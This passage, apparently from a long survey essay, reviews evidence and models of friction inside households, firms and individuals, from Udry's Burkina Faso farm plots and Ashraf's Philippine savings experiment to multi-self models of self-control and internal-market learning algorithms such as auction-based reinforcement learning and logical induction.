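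Udry estimated that reallocating labour and manure among the plots in these comparisons would raise their output by 5.89 per cent (about 6 per cent in the version published in 1996). A simple example shows how a 30 per cent difference in yields can go with so small a gain. Suppose a plot's output is 100 times the square root of the labour it gets, and that the husband's plot gets 9 units and the wife's gets 4. His plot produces 300 and hers 200, a third less. Giving each plot 6.5 units would raise their combined output from 500 to about 510, a gain of only 2 per cent. As with small transaction costs, the household's choices can differ greatly from a single agent's even when the loss of output is small.

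The study also found that reallocating inputs among all the households in a village would have raised output by 13 per cent, about twice the gain from reallocating them within households. These villages had almost no market for labour or land, and people in the same household have more reason to help one another than neighbours do. Yields also varied hardly more across a household's plots than across a single farmer's. But that comparison combines every kind of misallocation, so it is less likely to detect a difference between men and women than a test designed for that purpose.

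The main rival explanation is that women get worse land in ways the survey didn't record. Udry argues against this indirectly, using what the survey did record. When he omits all the recorded plot characteristics, the difference in yields disappears, because women's plots are smaller and small plots yield more per hectare. Men's and women's plots are similar in slope and soil type, so women's land is as good as men's or better in the respects he can observe. He admits it could still be worse in others, for example if suitors offered brides land that looked good but had faults only the men knew about. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, say it is still unresolved whether observed or unobserved factors cause the difference.

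Two other explanations fit the data less well. One is that distance makes it wasteful to send workers to some fields, but the difference persists on plots within 100 metres of home. The other is that women farm less intensively because they teach their children on the same land, but children would then be expected to work more on their mothers' plots, and they work less.

Udry measured a shortfall but didn't isolate the friction that caused it. He suggests that a woman who kept renting land to her husband might lose her claim to it, and that spouses can't easily check how hard they work on each other's fields, but he tested neither explanation. Markus Goldstein and Udry later found some support for the first in Ghana, where people with less secure rights to their land left it fallow less often for fear of losing it, which lowered their yields.

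Later research has confirmed the inefficiency in some places and qualified it in others. In 2005, Richard Akresh found the same pattern in the area Udry had studied, but not in other areas covered by a national survey. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) rejected efficiency for both extended and nuclear families, but in nuclear families, individually farmed plots yielded almost as much as collectively farmed ones.

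The gap in yields may also be between the head of the household and everyone else, rather than between men and women. In later data from Burkina Faso, household heads had the highest yields, and other men's yields were about the same as women's. There is a hint of this in Udry's own data, where household heads got higher yields than their sons and other male relatives. His survey could not separate a head's private plots from the communal plots he ran to feed the whole family. Everyone has a reason to work on the communal plots because everyone eats from them. Some of the gap may therefore come from an arrangement that gets people to work on those plots without supervision but leaves too little work for the others.

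### What spouses do when nobody is watching

Unlike a farm survey, an experiment can show what happens when a couple's information changes. In *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, Ashraf (2009) recruited 146 married couples through a rural bank in the Philippines. Each person received 200 pesos, about a day's wage, and could deposit it in their own bank account, their spouse's account or a joint account, or spend it on themselves with a gift certificate that only they could use, for a limited time. Ashraf chose these options because couples would find them hard to undo at home.

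She assigned couples at random to one of three conditions:

| Condition | What the spouse knew | Discussion beforehand | What men tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | As little as possible about the money or the options | No | Put the money in their own accounts |
| Public | The money and options at the start, the choice afterwards | No | Committed it to spending on themselves |
| Negotiation | The money, the options and the choice as it was made | Required | Put it in their wives' accounts |

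To protect secrecy in the private condition, Ashraf had each person make eight decisions and then roll a nine-sided die. Eight of the results each put one of those decisions into effect, and the ninth led to a random draw from all the possible outcomes. A husband whose wife found out where the money had gone could therefore say it was bad luck.

The men's choices changed depending on who was watching, while a single agent's would not. This happened mainly among men whose wives controlled the household's savings. Women as a whole showed no such pattern, but women whose husbands controlled the savings behaved like those men. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making in the Philippines* (2014) notes that both men and women who didn't control the household's money were more likely to hand money over after negotiating.

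Ashraf explains this as an attempt to get round a marriage contract. In the Philippines, a husband usually hands his pay to his wife and gets back an allowance. He may keep some of the pay and report made-up expenses, a practice so common that Tagalog has a word for it, *kupit*. When his wife will learn about the money but can't yet intervene, spending it is a better way to keep it from her than hiding it. One participant compared the public condition to stopping at a bar on the way home, since he would already be drunk by the time his wife found out.

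In the public condition, where everything was revealed, many men still spent the money on themselves instead of putting it into the common budget, so private information was not the only obstacle. Men handed the money over only after discussing it with their wives. Ashraf's explanation is that a wife can punish her husband more severely for ignoring a wish she has just expressed than for guessing wrong, so talking made the old contract easier to enforce.

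The experiment doesn't fully support this interpretation. The private condition hid the money, the options and responsibility for the result together, so the results don't show which of them mattered. The negotiation condition required discussion but also made each choice visible immediately. The study also doesn't measure whether the couple lost overall, since money in a husband's account may still benefit them both. It does show that a couple's financial decisions can depend on who knows what, even when the money and the options stay the same.

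### A better die that the cutters didn't want

In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) came closer to removing a friction and measuring the result. They studied football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a cluster of about 135 firms that produces 30 million balls a year. Workers use a metal die and a press to cut the 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons of the usual design from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a die that fits more pentagons on a sheet. It reduces the material cost per pentagon by 6.76 per cent and total costs by about 1 per cent, in an industry where profit margins average 8 per cent.

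In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random and expected most to use it. Fifteen months later, only five of those firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it. The other firms mostly blamed resistance from their employees.

The employees had good reason to resist the new die, because over 90 per cent of the firms paid them by the piece and the die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. A cutter who earned $150 a month and worked 10 per cent slower would lose $15 a month. Ten such cutters would lose $150 between them, while the median firm stood to save about $413, so a slightly higher piece rate would have benefited everyone. But the owner needed the cutters to tell him whether the die worked, and some told him it didn't. One large firm, which paid a monthly salary and a performance bonus instead of a piece rate, bought 40 of the dies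 without having received a free one.

The researchers tested this hypothesis with a second experiment in September 2013. They randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. They gave every firm a reminder and offered the control group another demonstration. At each firm in the bonus group, they explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings each, if they showed the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those in the bonus group had adopted it, and none in the control group had.

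The sample is small, but if the offer had made no difference, all five of these adopters would have been in the bonus group only about 2 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the median firm, the savings from the die would cover the $270 in less than a month.

The friction here combines a conflict of interest with private information, as in the bargaining of Myerson and Satterthwaite. The bonus rewarded workers for showing what the die could do, so they no longer gained by hiding it. But the treatment also included an explanation, and owners may have responded to the reminder that their workers had a reason to mislead them. Atkin and colleagues argue that greater attention to the die can't account for the result by itself. They also reject the possibility that the payment simply covered the fixed cost of switching, because it can't explain both why so few firms adopted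 the die at first and why such a small sum had such a large effect.

It remains unclear why the owners didn't offer a bonus themselves. They may never have thought of it, or the drawbacks of changing the pay scheme may have outweighed the benefits, perhaps because workers would resent a change. Atkin and colleagues say the two explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. The difference matters for the thesis because only the second involves a transaction cost between members, whereas an owner could overlook a good idea even if he worked alone.

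### Groups in the laboratory

Groups in laboratory experiments often do better than individuals. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed this research in 2012 and concluded that groups usually behave more like the rational, self-interested person in textbook theory than individuals do.

In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons all the way through, they all choose 0. Teams of three don't start out much closer to 0 than individuals do, but they move toward it faster over repeated rounds. Groups also make fewer mistakes about probability. When people read a description of a politically active woman named Linda, many judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who discuss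 the question in threes make this mistake much less often than people who answer alone.

These groups face few of the frictions that the families and firms faced. Their members usually share the winnings equally, know the same facts, and can talk as much as they like, so the argument about free bargaining predicts good results. But it doesn't explain why groups do better than one person. On problems with a demonstrable answer, such as the Linda problem, a group needs only one member who sees the answer and can convince the others. That member has every reason to speak up, unlike the cutter who understood the new die and had a reason to keep quiet about it.

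Groups have less of an advantage when no member can prove that an answer is right. In 2007, Bettina Rockenbach and colleagues compared how teams and individuals chose among lotteries. The teams earned more on average while taking less risk, but their choices were no more consistent with expected utility than individuals' choices. Ian Bateman and Alistair Munro ran a similar comparison with established couples in 2005 and found that the couples' joint choices departed from expected utility in the same ways as choices people made alone.

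## One person modelled as a group with internal friction

Disagreement between spouses can't explain inconsistencies that people also show when they choose alone. One response is to look for disagreement inside each person. If frictions can make a group inconsistent even when each member is consistent, an inconsistent person may be like such a group.

Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo point out in a VoxEU column that economic models used to treat a firm as a single player that turned inputs into outputs. Economists learned more about firms once they studied the conflicts and hidden information inside them. Brocas and Carrillo want to study a person in the same way.

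The inference from inconsistency back to friction is weaker, because inconsistency can have other causes. The shopper who had never tasted anchovy had a gap in her preferences without any inner conflict. A useful model therefore has to specify who the sub-agents are, what each one wants and knows, and what stops them from agreeing.

### A planner and a series of doers

People often choose to restrict their own options, although a textbook consumer can never gain from having fewer. In an essay published by Chicago Booth, the economist Richard Thaler recalls dinner guests who were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, mention Christmas clubs, savings schemes that stayed popular even though they paid no interest for many years.

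Thaler and Shefrin (1981) model a person as one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about its own satisfaction. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers but can't spend or save anything. No sub-agent has private information. The doers fail to agree because they never exist at the same time. Tuesday's doer would pay Monday's to leave some money, but Monday's doer is gone by the time Tuesday's has any.

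The planner can influence a doer through rules, which limit the doer's spending, or through guilt, which makes spending less enjoyable. Suppose Ellen has $100 for two days. Spending c dollars in a day gives that day's doer 2√c units of satisfaction, and guilt subtracts g units for each dollar spent. The planner wants the highest total.

| Control | Spent on Monday | Spent on Tuesday | Total satisfaction |
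|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | 20.0 |
| Guilt | $20 | $80 | 22.4 |
| A binding rule | $50 | $50 | 28.3 |

A doer with guilt g stops spending at 1/g² dollars, and by then guilt has cancelled half its enjoyment. The planner therefore allows little spending on Monday and leaves most of the money for Tuesday, when guilt is unnecessary because there is no later doer to protect. A binding rule limits spending without this loss of enjoyment. Ellen's planner would be as well off with $62.50 and a rule as with $100 and guilt, so a savings scheme that pays no interest can be a good bargain.

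Shefrin and Thaler call the shortfall an agency cost, the economists' term for what a firm loses when its employees don't share the owner's aims. A bank owner who interviews loan applicants himself may tell an employee to rely on a credit score instead, since an employee could use interviews carelessly or dishonestly. The score is cruder but harder to abuse. A personal rule against borrowing has the same advantage and drawback. Some students turn down subsidised loans at 3 per cent, even though they could make a sure gain by putting the money in a savings account.

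A predictable change of mind doesn't by itself justify a rule. Suppose a man prefers fish when he shops in the afternoon but knows he'll want meat at dinner. He has no reason to buy fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz explained self-imposed limits as a response to changing preferences alone. Shefrin and Thaler added the planner to judge which preference is right, though their model assumes without proof that the planner should win.

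The model predicts that compulsory pensions will raise total saving, because they restrain doers without relying on guilt. In a 1974 analysis of survey data, Alicia Munnell found that people with pensions reduced their other saving by less than 1 per cent of their income, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. People who like saving may choose employers that offer pensions, and standard theory makes no clear prediction to compare with the model's, partly because pensions receive favourable tax treatment.

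In interviews in Denver, people said how large a bonus today they would want in place of $100 in a year. Their answers implied average interest rates between 36 and 122 per cent, depending on the group and the question. Most thought they could borrow at between 5 and 20 per cent, yet 81 per cent said they wouldn't borrow $1,000 in cash at those rates, though anyone that impatient should want to. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that people have rules against borrowing which don't apply to unexpected gifts. The researchers who ran the interviews concluded that the method exaggerated people's impatience.

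### Bargaining between successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie's model has no planner. Its sub-agents are the same person at successive moments, and each overvalues rewards that are about to arrive. In his model, the value of a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, so a reward worth A now is worth A/(1 + kD) if it is D days away, where k measures impatience.

Suppose k is 1, and each evening Ellen can either eat a doughnut worth 4 units immediately or skip it and feel better the next day, which is worth 7. A week ahead, the doughnut is worth 4/8, or 0.50, and skipping it is worth 7/9, or 0.78, so she plans to skip it. When the evening comes, the doughnut is worth 4 and skipping it is worth only 3.5, so she eats it. Each evening's self wants the others to skip their doughnuts while it eats its own. They all have the same information, but no court can enforce an agreement between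 them.

Ellen can still resist if she treats tonight's choice as evidence of what she'll do later. If eating tonight means eating for ten evenings, the ten doughnuts are worth 11.7 to tonight's self and skipping them all is worth 14.1. Shefrin and Thaler describe this as a private side bet, in which a person stakes all the benefits of a habit on each act. They add that it works only if the person believes one lapse would endanger the habit.

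Grouping the evenings wouldn't help if Ellen discounted the future at a constant rate. Each later evening would then be a scaled-down copy of the first, so whichever choice was better for one would be better for all ten. Ainslie's model therefore predicts that people who choose for a series of occasions at once will be more patient than people who choose for one at a time.

But the model often can't predict what Ellen will do on a particular night. If she thinks of tonight as an exception, she eats, and if she thinks that one lapse leads to others, she abstains. Either belief can turn out to be correct. In *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie tries to explain how someone can resist a temptation while paying full attention to it. He accepts that a purely hyperbolic model no longer gives a unique prediction from a person's incentives. There was no unique prediction for the two people who each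 demanded a share of a dollar, either. Ainslie's website, Picoeconomics, uses this bargaining to explain addiction, compulsiveness and even why pain is so hard to ignore. That range is impressive, but a mechanism that can produce either choice will easily fit many cases.

### A part that knows and a part that controls

*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) adds private information. One part of the brain cares only about present enjoyment and effort. The other looks ahead and can restrict the first, but it doesn't know how much the person would enjoy consuming something today.

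In a two-period version that Brocas and Carrillo (2005) presented earlier, the myopic part's payoff on day t is

θₜu(cₜ) − nₜ,

where cₜ is consumption, nₜ is work, u is a function with diminishing returns, and θₜ is how much consumption matters that day. Only the myopic part knows θₜ. The controlling part wants the highest total over both days. The person can save or borrow at interest between the two.

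Suppose the interest rate is 25 per cent, so each hour of work Ellen puts off today adds 1.25 hours to tomorrow's work. She can work up to 10 hours today and consume either 2 or 6 units, each costing an hour's pay. Ordinary and special days are equally likely. The extra 4 units are worth 3 hours of effort to her on an ordinary day and 8 on a special day. Because they add 5 hours to tomorrow's work, the controlling part wants her to consume them only on special days. It wants her to work 10 hours today whether the day is ordinary or special.

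If the controlling part simply asked what kind of day it was, the myopic part would always report a special one, because it bears none of tomorrow's cost. Nor can the controlling part offer a reward for honesty later, since today's myopic part doesn't care about later. It can, however, tie today's consumption to today's work:

| Policy | Ordinary day | Special day | Average loss, in hours of effort |
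|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling part knows the kind of day | 2 units, 10 hours | 6 units, 10 hours | 0 |
| Consumption tied to work | 2 units, 7 hours | 6 units, 10 hours | 0.375 |
| Always allow 6 units | 6 units, 10 hours | 6 units, 10 hours | 1 |
| Never allow more than 2 | 2 units, 10 hours | 2 units, 10 hours | 1.5 |

On an ordinary day, claiming the extra consumption would give the myopic part 3 hours' worth of enjoyment but also 3 more hours of work, so it gains nothing. On a special day, it gains 5 hours' worth by taking the offer. To make honest reporting worthwhile, Ellen has to put off 3 hours of work on ordinary days, which then takes her 3.75 hours the next day. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem likewise involves accepting some waste to get honest reports.

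Brocas and Carrillo (2006) summarise the general rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". Private information creates this link between today's consumption and today's work. If the controlling part knew everything, people who consumed more over their lives would still work more over their lives, but today's consumption would be unrelated to today's work. One could look for this link in people's spending, although a hard day's work might also make people want a treat for other reasons.

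When the myopic part instead exaggerates how rewarding a good will be, the best rule is a cap on consumption, with free choice below it. The cap prevents the worst overconsumption but still lets the person use information that only the myopic part has.

The rule depends on assuming that the forward-looking brain system is in charge and that the myopic one has private information. Brocas and Carrillo said in 2005 that there was no evidence yet for either assumption, although experiments supported a conflict between the two systems and limits on what parts of the brain know about one another. In their later model, presented in *Value computation and modulation* (2021), the friction is the cost of control. One brain system calculates the value of food from its taste, and another adjusts that value at a cost, for instance to allow for health.

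*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) examines how a coordinating region might share limited energy among brain systems when only each system registers how much it needs. Suppose an easy task needs 4 units and a hard one needs 8, but only 10 are available, and the harm from a shortage grows with its square. A coordinator with full information would provide 3 and 7, leaving each task 1 unit short. Without that information, it can guarantee each system 5 units and give either one whatever the other leaves. The easy task then gets all 4 units it needs and the hard one gets 6.

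The paper notes that people do perform easy tasks perfectly and hard ones worse, which wouldn't happen if the coordinator knew every system's needs. But a single system with a fixed capacity would produce the same pattern. A more distinctive prediction of the paper is that a system that needed a lot of energy in the past should get more of it now, even if past needs don't predict present ones.

*The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain*, a working paper, offers an explanation for why parts of one brain might have conflicting aims even though they share a body. In this explanation, the part with information about current conditions can't have a utility function that covers everything relevant. The best design therefore gives that part biased desires and limited self-control, which makes inner conflict a side effect of a good solution to a problem of private information.

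### Thinking as a transaction cost

Vallier (2015), in *Is Economic Rationality in the Head?*, uses the idea of transaction costs without dividing the person into parts. He calls the effort of thinking and deciding a subjective transaction cost. Choices that look irrational may be reasonable once we count this effort.

Suppose a shop sells 340 grams of coffee for $4.25 and 500 grams for $6.00. The larger packet is cheaper by weight and saves a shopper 25 cents on 500 grams. If she would rather lose 25 cents than work this out, it is reasonable for her to guess, even if she guesses wrong. A label that gives the price per 100 grams, $1.25 for the smaller packet and $1.20 for the larger, removes most of the effort, and she buys the cheaper coffee.

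On Vallier's theory, institutions work like this label. They make good decisions easier, which helps people come closer to the predictions of textbook economics. The shopper does the reasoning, and the label aids it. Others give institutions more of the credit. In 1993, for example, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder described markets as a partial substitute for individual rationality.

Even Robinson Crusoe would face these costs, so they are not transaction costs in the sense used for groups. Vallier also rejects the philosopher Don Ross's account of a person as a coalition of sub-agents, because he thinks it wrongly dismisses conscious experience as evidence. His theory therefore has a single agent, who faces costs but does not bargain internally.

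Like the broad definition of transaction costs, the theory could end up explaining every mistake. It needs a way to measure the effort independently of the mistake, and Vallier suggests that research on willpower might provide part of one. He also mentions Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, who argue that simple rules sometimes take less effort than complex calculation and are also more accurate. Where that is true, the effort of thinking isn't needed to explain why people use simple rules.

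### How much can extra selves explain?

In 2002 Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler worked out how many selves it takes to explain a person's choices if different selves can be in charge of different choices. Suppose David picks one topping at a time from various menus drawn from the same five toppings. Five selves, each ranking a different topping first, can explain any choices he makes, even if he made them by rolling a die, because whichever topping he picked, we can say that the self who ranks it first was in charge.

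A model with one self fewer than the number of options can always account for a person's choices. As the number of options grows, almost every possible pattern of choices needs that many selves. A model with nearly as many selves as options therefore explains nothing, but if two selves account for someone's choices among twenty options, that regularity is unusual and deserves an explanation.

Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen considered models in which all the selves contribute to every choice, and the way they combine can depend on the options available. They counted a person's departures from consistent choice as mistakes. For a broad class of these models, five selves per mistake are generally enough to reproduce the behaviour. Fixing the number of selves and their aims beforehand makes such a model refutable, because the modeller can't then add selves to explain each new mistake.

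*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, an essay on LessWrong, shows how easily the number of sub-agents can grow. It describes Eric, who learned as a child that refusing requests was unsafe and developed a "protector" that makes him agree to everything. As an adult he is overcommitted, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. The story is plausible, but it explains each puzzling habit by adding a sub-agent. *Dual Process Theories in Behavioral Economics and Neuroeconomics*, a critical review, reports a similar concern, that revised versions of two-system theories have become hard to refute.

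The economic models are less flexible, because each limits what its sub-agents can want and do:

| Model | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Planner and doers | People who often give in to a temptation refuse free and binding limits on it |
| Successive selves | People are no more patient when they choose for a series of occasions at once |
| Brain with private information | What people consume on a given day has no connection with how much they work that day |
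| Subjective transaction costs | Mistakes remain just as common when thinking becomes easier or more is at stake |

None of these would be decisive alone. For example, someone might refuse a binding limit because she fears an emergency. Brocas and Carrillo argue in their column that theories based only on behaviour leave too much freedom in choosing a model, and that measuring brain activity can narrow the choice. Such measurements can show that two systems are active during a decision, but they don't by themselves show that the systems have separate aims.

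### One agent who saves on thinking

Herbert Simon's approach to bounded rationality models a person as a single agent with limited time and ability. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates one of its methods, satisficing, with a traveller who needs a hotel room. She wants one that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four requirements. She may therefore reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely satisfactory one for $149.

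A committee whose members each hold a veto could make the same choice. If its four members judged price, distance, stars and breakfast respectively, the member for distance would veto the $100 room. The committee would also reject any room without breakfast, even if the saving would more than pay for breakfast elsewhere, because its members can't compensate one another. The booking alone doesn't show whether the traveller has four sub-agents or is a single agent following a checklist.

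Explaining the mistake to her would help to show whether she has conflicting aims or was only saving effort. Thorstad thinks she would probably change her mind if she saw the comparison, which suggests that she was only saving effort. Members with opposed aims would still disagree after seeing it. The essay on LessWrong makes a similar distinction. Someone who does his chores in a slow order will usually switch when a friend points it out, but someone who knows he checks his phone too often may carry on doing it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), describing Thaler's Nobel-winning work, also separates self-control problems from limited reasoning, because people who can work out a plan may still lack the self-control to carry it out.

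The single-agent account has its own problem, an endless regress. If thinking takes effort, a person must decide how much of it to do, and that decision also takes thought, which requires another decision. Thorstad answers a related puzzle by judging an action separately from the thinking that led to it. When people hear that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many say the ball costs 10 cents (the right answer is 5). Relying on a quick method may have been reasonable, but the answer is still wrong. This distinction also limits Vallier's claim, because the effort of thinking can justify the shopper's decision to guess without making the more expensive coffee a good buy.

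Even hyperbolic discounting may not require several selves. Suppose Ellen is perfectly patient but can only estimate future rewards with some noise. Rewards are worth zero on average, and at a delay of D days the noise has D times the variance of the rewards. Her best guess of a reward's value is then her noisy estimate divided by 1 + D, which is Ainslie's formula with k equal to 1. On an average evening, she values 7 units of feeling better tomorrow at only 3.5, so she eats the doughnut.

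This Ellen has no reason to limit her later choices, because she expects to judge each reward better as it gets closer. Her impatience should also fade as she learns from experience how she feels the next day. If she instead has conflicting selves, experience alone won't remove the conflict, and the Ellen who plans a week ahead will pay to keep doughnuts out of the house.

Wanting fewer options doesn't prove that a person is in conflict with herself, since a shorter menu also takes less thought. A better test is whether she wants a restriction she can't undo. Someone who only wants to avoid deciding each month how much to save will be content with an automatic transfer she can cancel at any time. Someone who expects to be tempted will accept less interest for an account she can't withdraw from.

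## Algorithms that decide through an internal market

It is hard to tell whether a person contains sub-agents, but programmers can build a system out of them. In an internal market, simple programs trade or bid to determine what the whole system does. The programmer writes the rules, so the programs cannot break contracts and do not need a court to enforce them. Other frictions remain, and designers have spent decades finding and fixing them.

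### A kitchen that sells itself

Suppose a kitchen robot earns 10 points for a baked pizza and nothing for the steps before it. It runs three programs, which roll the dough, add the toppings and bake. At each step the programs bid for control of the kitchen. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, and keeps any reward. It then receives whatever the next winner bids. Each program starts with 10 points:

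| Step | Winner's action | Bid and who receives it | Reward | Wealth afterwards (roller, topper, baker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rolls the dough | 2, to the kitchen's first owner | 0 | 8, 10, 10 |
| 2 | Adds the toppings | 4, to the roller | 0 | 12, 6, 10 |
| 3 | Bakes the pizza | 7, to the topper | 10 | 12, 13, 13 |

The roller ends up 2 points richer, although its own step brought no reward. The payments only transfer points, so the gains of the three programs and the first owner add up to the 10 points for the pizza. A program that dropped the pizza on the floor would pay for control and then find no one to buy it. Since no program can bid more than it has, a few such losses would leave it with too few points to buy control again.

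Competition raises the bids. If a second program can bake equally well, the two will bid against each other until a topped pizza costs nearly 10 points. Adding toppings then becomes more profitable, so bids for rolled dough rise too. Designers usually give less weight to later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the bids approach 10 for baking, 9 for adding toppings and 8.1 for rolling.

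In reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, an action's Q-value is the total reward expected from taking it and then always taking the best available action, with later rewards discounted. If every program bids the Q-value of its action, the program with the best action always bids highest.

John Holland's bucket brigade, published in 1985, was an early algorithm that used an internal market. Its programs were simple rules that bid to post messages on a shared board, and the winners paid their bids to the winners of the previous step. Jürgen Schmidhuber let the programs set their own bids and required the system to conserve credit, so that every point one program paid went to another. If payments could create points, prices could stop reflecting rewards.

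In 1996 Eric Baum observed that the best bid is the Q-value. His Hayek machine added new programs, removed those that had gone broke, and enforced strict property rights. One program at a time owned the right to act and collect rewards, so a program that did damage bore the loss when it sold that right. A later design, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, gave the programs external memory for tasks in which they can't see everything relevant.

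### Honest bids and market bubbles

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) knew of no proof that any of these systems would make the best decisions overall. One difficulty was that winners paid the full amount they bid. If only one program can bake, it can win with a tiny bid, and the program that adds the toppings earns almost nothing because it receives that bid as payment.

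Their solution was a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. A program's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so the rule is incentive-compatible. The winner's gain is

reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step),

where γ is the discount for one step of delay.

This formula doesn't conserve credit, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. Suppose the baker bids 50 and the runner-up bids 5. The baker pays 5 but the topper receives 50, so a topped pizza seems to be worth 50 points even though it can earn only 10. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. The extra 45 points are a subsidy, much like the outside money that would have let Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller trade efficiently.

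Chang and colleagues include at least two copies of every program to prevent bubbles. Control is worth the same to each copy, so if the copies bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal and the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. They proved that bidding Q-values is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning no program can gain by changing only its own bid. In this equilibrium, the system as a whole follows the best possible policy.

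The proof doesn't show that the programs will reach this equilibrium, and worse ones exist. Suppose control is worth 1 point to one program and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to take its place, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Adding a copy of each program doesn't rule this out, because both copies could bid 0, and they too would have to pay 100 to win. Copies help in practice because they make overbidding risky while the programs are still learning and their bids vary.

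In one experiment, a system had to move along a row of six positions to earn a reward at the far end. No version learned the best policy without copies. The version that learned fastest used copies and gave the seller the buyer's full payment, which was the second-highest bid. When the seller received the highest bid instead, bubbles appeared even with copies, and the program for moving the wrong way outbid the one for moving the right way.

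In another experiment, a market of programs and a single learner each chose among the same ready-made skills for moving through two rooms. When the researchers moved the reward from a green goal to a blue one, the market adapted faster. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because each program in a market learns separately, though they call their evidence only suggestive. All of these experiments used small tasks.

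### Prices for mathematical claims

A market can also represent beliefs. Standard probability theory requires a person to be at least as sure of any mathematical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2, because 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies every other mathematical truth. It therefore can't describe someone who hasn't yet worked out a distant digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) represents such a person's beliefs as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a belief of 10 per cent.

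Each day, a slow process adds newly proved statements to a list, and traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. On each day, we value all of a trader's trades so far in every world consistent with the statements proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

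Suppose the market always charges 20 cents for a share in the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, and one in ten of these claims is true. A trader could sell these shares, risking a small fraction of its money each time and waiting to learn one digit before betting on the next. It could never lose more than it started with, and its profits would grow without limit. In a market that meets the criterion, the prices of these shares must therefore approach 10 cents if no efficient method can predict the digits better.

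This criterion is less strict than weak efficiency, because an efficient trader can still take a limited amount of money from a logical inductor (a market that meets the criterion). Suppose the market prices both a claim and its negation at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and will pay out exactly $1. Doing this once a day for a million days would earn $200,000. The market could still satisfy the criterion if it priced everything properly from then on.

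The criterion therefore puts no limit on how wrong the prices can be on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor guarantees on how fast it improves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't set an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do, or give useful estimates of how much computation a task will take.

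The traders' orders must also change gradually as prices change. For example, suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is true, so everyone wants to buy, and at 50 cents it is false, so everyone wants to sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. Because their orders must change gradually, they neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

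### Hypotheses that bid to decide

A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions. Choosing can be difficult when the result depends on the agent's own program. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always prefer the option it didn't choose. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this contradiction by judging an agent only by the rewards it receives, not by what another option would have given.

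Their agent faces an endless series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A bounded rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

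- **No overestimation.** For any positive number ε, however small, there is a round after which the agent's average estimate so far never exceeds its average reward so far by more than ε.
- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or there is a set of test rounds, in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended, that justifies the rejections. To justify them, the sum of reward minus promise over the tests so far must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

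Suppose each choice is between a sure reward of 0.4 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, which the agent can't predict better than a coin toss. One hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises 0.4. That option always pays 0.4, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some point on it must estimate a reward of at least 0.4.

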